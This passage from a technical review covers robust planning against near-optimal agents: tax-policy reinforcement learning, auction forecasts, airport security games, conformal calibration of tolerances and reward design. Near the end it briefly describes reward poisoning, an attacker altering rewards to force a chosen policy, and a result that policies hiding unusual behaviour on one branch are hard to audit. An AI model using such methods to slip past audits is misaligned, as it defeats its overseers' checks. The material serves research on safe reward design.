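| Learned on the tested type | 386 ± 2 | 683 ± 7 | 543 ± 6 | 137 ± 10 | 263 ± 0 | 135 ± 1 |
| Robust, ε = −30 | 375 ± 9 | 646 ± 6 | 514 ± 12 | 164 ± 9 | 266 ± 2 | 131 ± 2 |

The ordinary learned plan had the highest welfare among the taxpayers it trained on, but when their risk aversion rose from 0.23 to 0.27, its welfare fell well below that of having no taxes. In the paper's utility function, this increase lowers the value of one more unit of money by about 17 percent for someone who holds 100 units, so the taxpayers' reward changed more than the difference of 0.04 makes it seem.

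In every column of the table except the first, the gap between the robust plan and the best result is larger than their two standard errors added together. The robust plan scored 164 where the Saez formula scored 189, and 646 where the best learned plan scored 683. These numbers don't support the table's caption, where Zhao and colleagues write that the robust plan is again within a standard error of the best result for every type of taxpayer.

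Part of that gap is unavoidable, because in three columns the best plan had been trained on the same taxpayers it was tested on. Among plans that had not been trained on any of the altered taxpayers, the robust plan did best at a risk aversion of 0.11 and roughly tied for best at 0.19 and with very noisy taxpayers. It did worse than the Saez formula at 0.27 and slightly worse than the federal rates with noisy taxpayers. It was clearly better than the ordinary learned plan at 0.11 and 0.27 and about equal to it elsewhere. The 15 percent welfare gain in the paper's abstract matches the difference between the robust plan and no taxes in the original economy. The Saez formula, which needs no adversarial training, gains 17 percent in the same comparison.

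*Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a different economy, a macroeconomic simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Small changes to the simulator noticeably weakened policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Several kinds of adversarial training made the policies more resilient, both to the types of change used in training and to others. The adversary in this study represents differences between the simulator and the real economy, so the results support worst-case training in general more than the near-optimal set in particular.

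### How quickly forecasts widen

Peysakhovich and colleagues measured how informative a forecast is once the analyst allows for near-optimal behavior. They simulated 1,000 bids in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each auction had two bidders, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bidder bid half their valuation, which is the equilibrium strategy. The analyst sees only the bids and must predict revenue under other rules, such as a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid.

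The interval was already wide at ε = 0.01. Peysakhovich and colleagues equate this tolerance with a misoptimization of 4 percent, though it is 6 percent of a bidder's average payoff of 1/6. A mistake of either size is small for each bidder but has a large effect on revenue.

In a second-price auction, the best bid is one's full valuation. Bidding Δ less changes the result only if the rival's bid falls between the lower bid and the valuation. This happens with probability Δ, and the bidder then loses Δ/2 on average, so the expected loss is Δ²/2. But if everyone bids Δ less, revenue falls by about Δ. If each bidder accepts an expected loss of up to ε, revenue can therefore fall by about √(2ε), or 0.14 at ε = 0.01. Expected revenue is 1/3 with truthful bids and about 0.21 if every bidder bids 0.14 less, with no bids below zero.

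The same tolerance applies to the bids in the data. In the original auction, a bidder whose valuation is δ lower than their bid suggests has a shortfall of δ²/2, so every valuation could be 0.14 lower than the standard method infers. Combining the two effects lowers the predicted revenue to about 0.12, roughly a third of the original forecast. This kind of error grows with the square root of the tolerance, so halving it requires a tolerance four times smaller. Collecting more bids would not help much, since the statistical error from 1,000 bids was already far smaller than the interval.

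Some forecasts are uncertain even at tiny tolerances because the data contain little information about the relevant preferences. Suppose the original auction is second-price with a reserve of 0.5, the lowest price the seller accepts. People with valuations below 0.5 can't gain by bidding, so their bids reveal almost nothing about their valuations. The forecast interval is therefore very wide for a lower reserve, which would bring these people into the auction, and narrower for a higher one.

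The researchers found a similar problem in assigning students to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as it can before turning to second choices, a student may list school B first because they prefer it or because too many others want school A. In a simulation with three students and three schools, the data fit both explanations. Therefore, even at small ε, the researchers could not predict with certainty how welfare would change if students chose in random order instead.

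The rules being studied can also make a forecast more or less sensitive to the tolerance ε. In another simulation, eleven simulated people each reported their ideal point between 0 and 1. If the median report decides the outcome, someone with extreme views can misreport and lose little, because their report matters only if it lands in the middle. If the mean decides and each person pays for the effect of their report on everyone else, a misreport also changes what they pay. Truth-telling is optimal under both rules, but the inferred preferences responded very differently to ε.

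In all these cases, Peysakhovich and colleagues generated the data from exact equilibria. The intervals show how strongly a forecast depends on exact optimization, but the simulations don't test whether outcomes for real bidders or students fall inside them. The algorithm finds only local optima, so the true intervals may be wider.

### People attacking a model airport

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. In each game, three pirates guard eight doors, which stand for the airport's eight terminals, and the player picks a door to rob. If the door is unguarded, the player wins 1 to 10 points and the planner loses 1 to 10. If it is guarded, the player loses points and the planner gains some. The players in the main experiment were engineering students, who started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point.

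The experiment compared six ways of placing the guards. Three were the ordinary optimum, the maximin plan and equal probabilities for all placements. The other three were versions of COBRA. One had robustness alone, and two also modelled *anchoring*, people's tendency to assume that all possibilities are equally likely. One of these two lowered α, the assumed weight that players give to equal probabilities, as players saw more of the guards' positions, and the other kept it fixed. Before choosing a door, players saw either the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 rounds or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

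Pita and colleagues set ε to 2.5 points in all games. They chose a value above zero because people don't compute expected payoffs exactly, and they wanted plans that differed clearly from both the ordinary optimum and the maximin plan. At 2.5, three or four of the eight doors were in the near-optimal set. The researchers did not estimate ε from people's behavior and left a more precise method to later work.

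The experiment also didn't involve a learned reward. The screen showed both sides' payoffs, so ε had to cover only imprecise choices and any difference between points and what players wanted. For example, a cautious student might avoid a door with a large penalty even if its expected payoff was high. The experiment therefore tests whether guarding against near-optimal replies helps against people in a small, one-shot game. It can't show whether 2δ/(1−γ) is the right tolerance for a reward error of δ, or how shortfalls build up over a long series of decisions.

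### Separating robustness from anchoring

In the first three of the four games, a tiny deviation by the player could hurt the planner badly. The worst such deviation left the planner with an expected payoff of −4.56 in the first game, −4.21 in the second and −3.16 in the third. The fourth game was zero-sum, so COBRA without anchoring gave the same plan as the ordinary optimum.

When players saw the exact probabilities, the adjusted version of COBRA set α to zero, so any difference from the ordinary optimum came from robustness alone. Robustness helped in the first two games. In the third, where deviations did the least harm, the ordinary optimum did significantly better than every other plan in the main experiment. Pita and colleagues later tested α = 0.5 in this game with 40 new players. That plan averaged −1.35, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary optimum, but they had chosen the plan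 after seeing the earlier result.

The first game shows why robustness can help. The table gives the planner's expected payoffs and the players' choices when they knew the exact probabilities:

| Plan | Payoff the planner counts on | Payoff at the worst door | Players who chose a door at least that good for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% |
| Robustness alone | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
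| Robustness with α = 0.37 | −0.30 | −5.00 | 95% |
| Maximin plan | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

The ordinary optimum depended on players choosing one door, and only an eighth of them did. It averaged −2.19, worse than the maximin plan. The version with a fixed α averaged −0.33, close to the expected −0.30.

Under the plan with robustness alone, every door in the near-optimal set gave the planner at least −0.36. The table shows that 30 percent of players chose a door that was worse for the planner, so they were outside the set. Their shortfalls were at least 2.5 points, even though they knew all the payoffs and probabilities. Some of these choices did little harm, since three of the five doors outside the set gave the planner between −0.42 and −0.86. The other two gave −3.69 and −4.58.

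The gain from modelling anchoring is easiest to see when players had no observations. Their choices couldn't depend on the plan, so Pita and colleagues could score every plan against the same 40 choices. In the second game, the robust plan without anchoring averaged −1.46. Adding full anchoring (α = 1) raised the average to 0.70 by concentrating the guards on a few doors that look attractive to someone who assumes all doors are equally protected. With no observations, this version did significantly better than the ordinary optimum in the first three games. However, such a plan is nearly deterministic, so a player who learned it could easily exploit it.

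Anchoring should matter less as people observe more, but the fixed α did better than α = 0 in the first two games even when players saw the exact probabilities. In follow-up tests with exact probabilities, middle values of α did best in all three non-zero-sum games. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to evaluate a plan that spreads the guards very evenly, and then make choices that the planner didn't prepare for. If so, α may help partly by making the plan easier to evaluate, even when people aren't mistaken about the probabilities.

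### The challenge from quantal response

COBRA does not protect against a player whose reply falls outside the set, whereas a planner who assumes quantal response takes every reply into account. *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012) reports that an earlier comparison by Rong Yang and colleagues found that such a planner, called BRQR, did better than COBRA when players knew the exact probabilities.

*Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) compared the two approaches with players who had seen only five rounds. The researchers added anchoring to BRQR and ran two experiments, with 33 and 37 people. The quantal-response planner did better than COBRA in three of the four games, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tried many parameter settings for both methods and compared the best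 ones, which makes small differences less convincing.

In the fourth game, a poor estimate of λ, the attacker's precision, left one gate nearly open. A successful attack there earned the attacker 9 points and lost the planner only 3. With λ = 0.76, BRQR guarded the gate 44 percent of the time. Refitting λ to data from all four games lowered it to 0.12, which implies that attackers choose almost at random. BRQR then guarded the gate only 15 percent of the time, although an attacker could expect to earn about 6.4 points there, more than at any other gate. Half of the 18 players attacked it, and the planner lost an average of 2.2 points per attack.

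### A loss limit instead of a cutoff

A third method, MATCH, needs neither a cutoff nor a model of how people choose. Let j\* be the attacker's best reply to the plan x, and write u for the planner's payoff and v for the attacker's. MATCH maximizes u(x, j\*) subject to

u(x, j\*) − u(x, j) ≤ β · [v(x, j\*) − v(x, j)] for every other reply j.

(Targets that always have a guard are exempt.) The left side is what the planner loses if the attacker chooses j instead of j\*, and the bracket on the right is what the attacker loses. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 2 points can lower the planner's payoff by at most 2. Pita proves that β = 0 gives the maximin plan and that a large enough β gives the ordinary optimum.

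In the earlier matching game, the planner's ordinary optimum is to play the second action half the time, which earns 0.70. Under MATCH with β = 1, the planner plays it 23 percent of the time and earns 0.54 if the agent gives its best response. If the agent gives the other response, both sides lose 0.54. Under the ordinary optimum, the planner would lose 0.70 from the same deviation and the agent would lose nothing.

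MATCH is closely related to the near-optimal set because it guarantees the planner at least u(x, j\*) − βε whenever the attacker's shortfall is at most ε. A single MATCH plan therefore gives a guarantee for every tolerance ε. The guarantee also covers attackers who randomize, because both sides' expected losses are averages over the replies. MATCH solves the Lagrangian program for randomized replies with the multiplier λ fixed at β. The planner sets β, the most it may lose per unit of the attacker's shortfall, and doesn't have to specify how large that shortfall can be.

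*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced MATCH and described an experiment in which 253 people played 5,956 games under full, limited and no observation. The experiment used nine sets of payoffs with full observation and four in the other conditions. The paper also combined MATCH with COBRA's tolerance and anchoring for attackers who see little of the plan. It is two pages long and gives no figures for the results.

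### Which planner did better against people?

Pita's dissertation reports a larger comparison, with 363 people and 8,823 games. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and always saw the exact probabilities. They earned $1.50, plus or minus 15 cents per point in five randomly chosen games. Pita excluded people who failed to pick an obviously best gate in two test games.

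MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in two of the four sets of payoffs from Yang and colleagues' study, and there was no clear difference in the other two. But the two methods' plans were very similar in these games, so Pita generated 1,000 new sets of payoffs and selected 100 in which the difference between the plans ranged from small to large. MATCH used β = 1 throughout, and BRQR used λ = 0.75, based on earlier data.

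MATCH was significantly better in 42 of the 100 games and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. At the 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about five significant results, so the 42 are strong evidence for MATCH under these conditions. In 83 of the games, the observed choices differed significantly from the frequencies that quantal response predicted. Even in the other 17, where the model may have fitted, BRQR was significantly better in only three games and MATCH in two.

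A badly chosen λ could explain the result, so Pita refitted λ separately in 15 of the 42 games that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With 41 new players, MATCH was significantly better in 8 games, and neither method was significantly better in the other 7. The test rejected quantal response in all 15. The choice of games favors MATCH, since some of its earlier wins were probably partly luck. But BRQR had data from people who had played the same games, which a planner facing a new situation would not have.

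*Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) suggests that quantal response fit so poorly because of the payoff in its formula. BRQR assumes that people are more likely to choose a target with a higher expected value, but expected value may not drive their choices.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues tested a planner built on this idea, called SU-BRQR, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013). It replaces expected value with a weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty, and estimates the weights from people's choices. For instance, someone who cares more about avoiding guards than expected value warrants gets a large weight on the guard's probability.

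SU-BRQR did better than MATCH in a new, larger game once it had enough data. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues also tested it on security intelligence experts, who are closer than students or online workers to the people such plans are meant for. The experts behaved more rationally than the online workers, but SU-BRQR still did better than a plan that assumed perfect rationality. Its advantage over MATCH was more limited. MATCH's loss limit thus did better than quantal response based on expected value, even after Pita refitted λ, but worse than a model that better described what people weigh and had enough data to fit it.

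## When does the true behavior fall outside the set?

If the reward estimate is correct, the tolerance 2δ/(1−γ) + κ reduces to κ, the return that the agent loses by acting suboptimally. This loss can be large even for a competent agent, because an agent that does well at every step can still fall far short of the optimal return over a whole task.

### Small errors over long tasks

In the running example, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 2, an agent that gives up 0.11 reward at every step falls outside the set. At γ = 0.99, an agent falls outside the set if it gives up just 0.021 per step. A value of κ measured on short tasks is therefore too small for long ones.

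The loss can grow faster if a single mistake ruins the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) considers an agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from an error, so it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. If p is 0.99 and a completed task is worth 1, the expected loss is 0.10 for a ten-step task and 0.63 for a hundred-step task. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

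This formula assumes a constant error rate, and the language models that Sinha and colleagues tested did worse than that. Each model received a dictionary that gave a number for every word. In each turn it saw one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, 86 percent of runs would have been free of errors.

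To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record had more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. The best of those in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. For the other models, an error rate measured early in a task understates the later error rate.

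People's shortfall also varies widely between tasks. In one task, the better option changed without warning and the feedback was unreliable. According to *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people scored on average only 0.023 below a near-optimal strategy, which scored 0.739.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, found a much larger gap. They had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire on a 10 × 10 map. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and every tile that caught fire reduced the reward by one. In some games the player could pick any burning tile, and in others only tiles that a trained AI agent rated as close to the best. With the best number of tiles to choose from, players earned about 30 percent more reward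 than when they could pick any burning tile. The optimal policy does at least as well as these assisted players, so unassisted players fell short of it by at least that much. If a planner applied the first task's tolerance of a few percent to this game, the set would exclude the average unassisted player's behavior.

### Habits and random slips

No random slip earns more than the best action, so the losses from slips don't cancel out. But over a long task these losses add up to a predictable total, whereas habits make some agents much worse than others.

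Suppose picking the wrong option lowers the reward by 0.5 at each step, and γ is 0.95. In one population, everyone picks it 10 percent of the time, independently at each step, so everyone's shortfall is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. In another population, one person in ten always picks it and the others never do. The average shortfall is still 1, but it is 10 for those who always pick the wrong option. A tolerance of 2 therefore includes everyone in the first population but excludes a tenth of the second.

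In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI models' mistakes are. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each task at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, variance's share of the error rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was less clear.

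On long tasks, these models' errors therefore seem to come more from slips than from fixed habits. But slips within one attempt can depend on each other, as the effect of earlier mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows. The share of variance also doesn't measure the size of the total error, which the planner needs to set ε.

### A distribution over whole policies

The usual form of quantal response for sequential tasks cannot represent habits. It gives each sequence of states and actions a probability proportional to exp(λ × return). *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that under this model, once we know the current state, the agent's earlier actions do not help predict its next one.

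One example is a person who walks to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person has taken A four days in a row. With a fixed reward function, quantal response still predicts B for day five with high confidence. If it gave A a 10 percent probability each day, it would treat the four days as a one-in-10,000 coincidence.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential formula to policies instead of sequences:

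p(π) ∝ exp(λ · J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The person draws one policy and then keeps to it. Each observed action makes the policies that favor it more likely, so four days of route A lead to a prediction of A on day five.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current state and a vector of random numbers that stays the same throughout an episode, and returns a probability for each action. Each vector gives a different policy. Training favors both high returns and variety among the policies. A second network estimates this variety by learning to distinguish the generated policies from ones drawn at random. The random policies usually take the same action each time they reach a given state, which builds in the assumption that people are consistent. The researchers then simulate episodes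 with 50,000 of the generated policies and train another network to predict each action from the ones before it. None of these steps uses human data, but they require a known reward function.

Overcooked is a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. In recordings of people playing it in three different kitchens, neither quantal response nor an optimal policy predicted the players' next actions better than random guessing in any kitchen. The policy distribution, which could learn only from the current episode of about three minutes, did almost as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players.

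However, most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting inactivity. This is why a version that ignored the reward completely seemed to rival the policy distribution. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these actions, quantal response looked better than before, but the policy distribution still beat it.

They also trained artificial cooking partners on each model of human behavior and tested them with a simulated player that imitated recorded human play, rather than with real people. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on quantal response in all three kitchens. Giving partners a memory of the other player's earlier actions made little difference, perhaps because partners with memory are harder to train.

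The near-optimal set contains exactly the policies for which exp(λ · J(π)) is at least exp(−λε) times its maximum, but it can still exclude nearly every agent that the distribution predicts. Suppose a task has 100 separate decisions with two options each, and the worse option always lowers the return by 0.05. At λ = 10, the value used for Overcooked, an agent chooses the worse option in about 38 of the 100 decisions, so its return is typically about 1.9 below the maximum. The shortfall is rarely less than 1.4. A set with ε = 1 therefore excludes almost every agent, even though it contains the single most likely policy, which makes no mistakes.

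### Options the agent does not have

An agent can also fall short because the best option in the planner's model isn't actually available to it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) examines how this misleads a robot that learns a reward from demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but lacks the skill to keep the cup level. The *choice set* contains all the movements this person can demonstrate. The robot has to guess this set, and uses quantal response to compare the demonstration with the other movements in its guess.

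Suppose the best the person can do is spill 75 percent of the coffee. The robot starts out considering two rewards equally likely, one for spilling as little as possible and one for spilling as much as possible. Each reward changes by 1 between an empty and a full cup, and λ is 5. If the robot assumes the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, it becomes 92 percent confident that the person wants to spill coffee. If it assumes the only options were 75 and 100 percent, it becomes 78 percent confident that the person wants the cup upright.

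Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person always makes the best available choice, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. This is because the best choice from a set is also the best choice from any subset that includes that choice. If the robot's set contains only the demonstration, every reward explains the demonstration equally well, so the robot learns nothing.

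Waiting for the person to reveal the whole choice set takes too long, because people teaching a task rarely show their worst options. If there are two options and λ is 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent. Jonnavittula and Losey instead build the choice set from noisy or simplified versions of the person's own demonstrations.

Once the reward is known, however, underestimating the options is no longer cautious. Suppose the best job in the tax authority's model is worth 1 a year to a household, but the best job it can reach without a car is worth 0.8. At γ = 0.95, the household's shortfall is 0.2 × 20 = 4, twice the tolerance of 2, even though it makes no mistakes and the authority has its reward right. If the authority instead leaves out a job that the household can take, no value of ε will bring taking that job into the set. A planner who is unsure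 of the options can compute a set for each plausible list of options and guard against all of these sets.

### Setting ε from observed behavior

The planner can try to measure the total shortfall that reward errors, habits and missing options cause under the learned reward, instead of bounding each one separately.

The agent's shortfalls under r̂ in n past tasks can be used to choose ε, provided those tasks played no part in fitting r̂. To cover a share 1 − α of new tasks, ε should be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these shortfalls, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 tasks and a target of 95 percent, this is the 95th smallest. If the next task is drawn the same way as the others, its shortfall is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of not exceeding ε. This is the basic rule of *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses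 past errors to bound the next one. For 95 percent coverage, the rule needs at least 19 tasks, because with fewer the required rank is larger than n and ε is infinite.

The rule requires no bound on the reward error and no model of the agent's mistakes. But its 95 percent coverage is an average over possible draws of both the 99 past tasks and the new one. For a particular set of 99 independent tasks, the true coverage will usually be between 91 and 98 percent. The rule can also fail for the same households every time. If 4 percent of households have an expensive habit, the set can exclude the true behavior of all of them while coverage still reaches 95 percent.

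In sequential tasks, the planner sees what the agent did but not its policy. Comparing the reward the agent collected with the best expected return would mix bad luck with bad choices. A better measure is the discounted sum of how much each action lost compared with the best action in the same state. The expected value of this sum equals the policy's shortfall. But a policy that loses 50 in 1 percent of runs has a shortfall of 0.5 and shows no loss in the other 99 percent. The rule bounds the loss in the next run, which isn't quite the same as establishing that the policy is in the set.

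### Calibrating rewards instead of shortfalls

In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) apply the quantile rule to the reward itself. Their motivating example is a ride-hailing company that wants to suggest good routes to drivers, based on the routes earlier drivers chose. Each driver has a slightly different idea of how long each road takes.

The method uses part of the data to estimate one list of road costs. For each remaining driver, it finds the list closest to this estimate that would make the chosen route optimal, and measures the angle between the two lists. A quantile of these angles sets the width of a range of costs around the estimate. With at least the chosen probability, the range contains costs that explain the next driver's route. This range is a calibrated version of the small set, which contains only policies that are exactly optimal for some reward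 near the learned one. The company suggests the route with the best worst case over the range.

Lin and colleagues tested this on simulated data from 1,000 decision makers. Compared with using a single estimate, it reduced the gap between the suggested and the truly best decision by 20 to 30 percent for routes and by 40 to 57 percent for choosing items under a weight limit. The suggestions were also 14 to 23 percent better by the simulated decision makers' own estimates. It gave no benefit for routes with only 160 observations, which were too few for both the estimate and the calibration. Most of the improvement came from raising the coverage from 0 to 50 percent, and higher coverage sometimes made the suggestions slightly worse.

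The coverage guarantee requires the next driver and trip to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The company's problem is also easier than the planner's, because its suggestion does not change the costs that drivers respond to.

### When a new plan breaks the calibration

A planner usually wants to know the effects of a plan that nobody has tried. Suppose that under the current tax schedule, full-time work is best for every household in the data, and they all work full time. Every shortfall is zero, so the quantile rule sets ε to 0. Under a new schedule, part-time work becomes better by 5. Households that work full time out of habit had no shortfall while full-time work was best, but they now fall short by 5 even though their behavior hasn't changed.

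Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that coverage falls by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new situations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a new schedule changes no probability by more than 0.10, coverage of 95 percent falls to 85 percent at worst.

In the lending example, a bank approves applicants above a certain credit score, and receiving a loan affects whether people repay. Suppose a loan changes the probability of repayment by 0.2, and moving the cutoff by 0.1 changes the decision for at most 20 percent of applicants. The distance is then at most 0.04, so coverage drops by at most four percentage points. For a tax schedule unlike any before it, the distance could be close to 1, which would leave almost no guaranteed coverage.

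The planner can collect new data after each change of plan, but may then need to change the plan again. Mahrous and Di Pietro study whether prediction sets can be valid at the point where this process settles. Their sensitivity L limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees coverage in every such environment from a finite amount of data must sometimes give a set that excludes nothing. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

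*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows that calibration can fail badly. In its simulation, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and avoids a zone around it, and the quantile rule sets the zone's radius. The prediction ignores the fact that the pedestrian moves away from the car. When the radius was calibrated once and then fixed, the pedestrian's path almost never stayed inside the zone, although the target was 90 percent. Recalibrating after every change of plan also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, and worked only after the plans had settled.

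The proposed solution is to widen the zone before each change, by the size of the change times a bound on how strongly the pedestrian can react. This kept coverage at the target throughout. The radius settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the calibration that failed. In a second simulation, with small drones that had all learned to avoid collisions, the other drones reacted so little that even the uncorrected methods remained safe.

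*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as the other agents respond. In simulations with two or three agents, it improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods.

The planner can add a similar margin to ε if the agent keeps its old behavior. When a new plan changes the learned return of every policy by at most d, the shortfall of an unchanged policy rises by at most 2d. In the example with part-time work, d is 5, so a margin of 10 covers the actual shortfall of 5. If the agent also changes its behavior, the planner needs a bound on that change too, and data from the old plan can't provide one.

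### Covering a habit with a large tolerance

Even when calibration works, an ε large enough to include a biased agent's behavior can also admit behavior that the agent would never show. Suppose that in the commuting example route B takes 30 minutes, A takes 35 and C takes 63. A person who takes A instead of B on all 20 working days of a month loses 100 minutes, so ε must be at least 100 to include this habit. That ε also admits taking C on three days and B on the rest, which loses 99 minutes, even if the person would never take C.

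The set then also contains a commuter who takes C on three days and B on the other 17, which loses 99 minutes. If the employer needs a replacement whenever the trip takes longer than 45 minutes, the worst case includes three replacements a month, although the person with the habit never needs one. More months of data wouldn't help, because the shortfall would be 100 every month, so the quantile rule would keep ε at 100.

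The employer can apply the quantile rule to the largest loss on any single day instead of the monthly total. That gives a limit of 5 minutes a day, which allows route A every day and rules out route C.

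## Can a reward be designed so that every near-optimal policy is acceptable?

When the modelled agent is a system trained on a reward, the designer knows the reward exactly but does not know which policy training will produce. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and very different policies may fall short by the same small amount. A cautious designer may therefore want a reward under which every near-optimal policy is acceptable.

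The alternative is to train first and inspect the result. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes an environment in which this fails. The system enters one of M branches at random. Every reward is 1, so all policies are optimal, but each candidate policy behaves unusually on exactly one branch. An auditor who looks up the policy's behavior in n states can identify that branch with probability at most (n+1)/M, which is about 10 percent for 100 lookups and 1,000 branches. The paper adds that auditing can be easy even with very many candidates if each lookup reveals a lot about the policy.

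### What a reward can single out

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a list of allowed actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because if always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north in some states and east in others.

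*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward can pick out more sets of acceptable policies if near-optimal policies count as well as optimal ones. Suppose a system chooses A or B at each of two visits, and the designer accepts anything except B both times. No reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal. But a reward of 1 for each A gives AA a return of 2, AB and BA a return of 1, and BB a return of 0, so the acceptable policies are exactly those within 1 of the optimum. If the designer accepts only AB and BA, no tolerance helps. The returns of AB and BA add up to the same total as those of AA and BB, so AB and BA can't both have higher returns than AA and BB.

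Abel and colleagues' algorithm takes a list of acceptable policies and, in polynomial time, either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterize any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

Safety requires less than an exact match. A reward may exclude some acceptable policies, as long as every near-optimal policy is acceptable.

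### Admissible policy teaching

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues study this weaker requirement in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022). The designer starts with an original reward R₀ and a list of forbidden actions for each state, and gives the system a modified reward R. A policy is *admissible* if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits.

They measure performance by a *score*, which is the return multiplied by 1−γ, or roughly the average reward per step. On this scale, the earlier tolerance of 2 at γ = 0.95 becomes 0.1. Let N(R) be the set of deterministic policies whose score under R is less than ε below the best. The designer solves

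min over R of { max over π in N(R) of [ ‖R₀ − R‖ − w · J₀(π) ] },

subject to every policy in N(R) being admissible. Here ‖R₀ − R‖ is the cost of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. J₀(π) is the policy's score under the original reward, and w is the weight on performance. The inner maximum makes the designer count on the worst performer in the set.

Earlier work on *reward poisoning* studied an attacker who changes a reward to force one chosen policy, so that every other policy scores at least ε lower. Admissible policy teaching lets several policies remain near-optimal, which can require a smaller change to the reward.

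Suppose a system handles one request per episode. The best action earns 1.0, a forbidden action earns 0.9, and ε is 0.5. The forbidden action earns only 0.1 less than the best, so it is in the near-optimal set. Lowering its reward by 0.4, to 0.5, excludes it. Raising the best action's reward to 1.2 and lowering the forbidden action's to 0.7 also excludes it, and is a smaller change when measured by the square root of the summed squared changes (0.28 instead of 0.40).

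If we add a third action that is allowed and earns 0.95, admissible policy teaching can leave its reward unchanged, so the cost stays at 0.28. Forcing the best action would also require the third action to earn 0.5 less than the best one. Banihashem and colleagues' formula then sets the rewards to about 1.28 for the best action and 0.78 for the other two, at a cost of 0.35.

### Rare states and random choices

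The set allows larger losses in rare states, so the gap has to be ε/μ, where μ is the share of (discounted) time spent in the state. If only 1 percent of requests are of this kind, the gap has to be 50, so the penalty rises from 0.4 to 49.9. Splitting the change is riskier when actions influence which states come up, because a bonus of 25 in a rare state rewards the system for seeking out that state.

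The calculation also assumes that training still comes within ε of the optimum after the change. If the request arises once in a million episodes, the penalty must be about 500,000, but a training run of 100,000 episodes has a 90 percent chance of never including the request. The system could then take the forbidden action without having received the penalty in training. Its shortfall would be at least ε, but the training data would not show this.

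Random choices cause a similar problem, which Banihashem and colleagues avoid by considering only deterministic policies. After the penalty of 0.4, the forbidden action trails by 0.5, so a policy that takes it with probability q falls short by 0.5q, which is below the tolerance for every q under 1. Limiting q to 1 percent would require a gap of 50, and no finite penalty brings q to zero. The theorem's guarantee would therefore not apply directly to a language model, which normally picks its words at random from a distribution.

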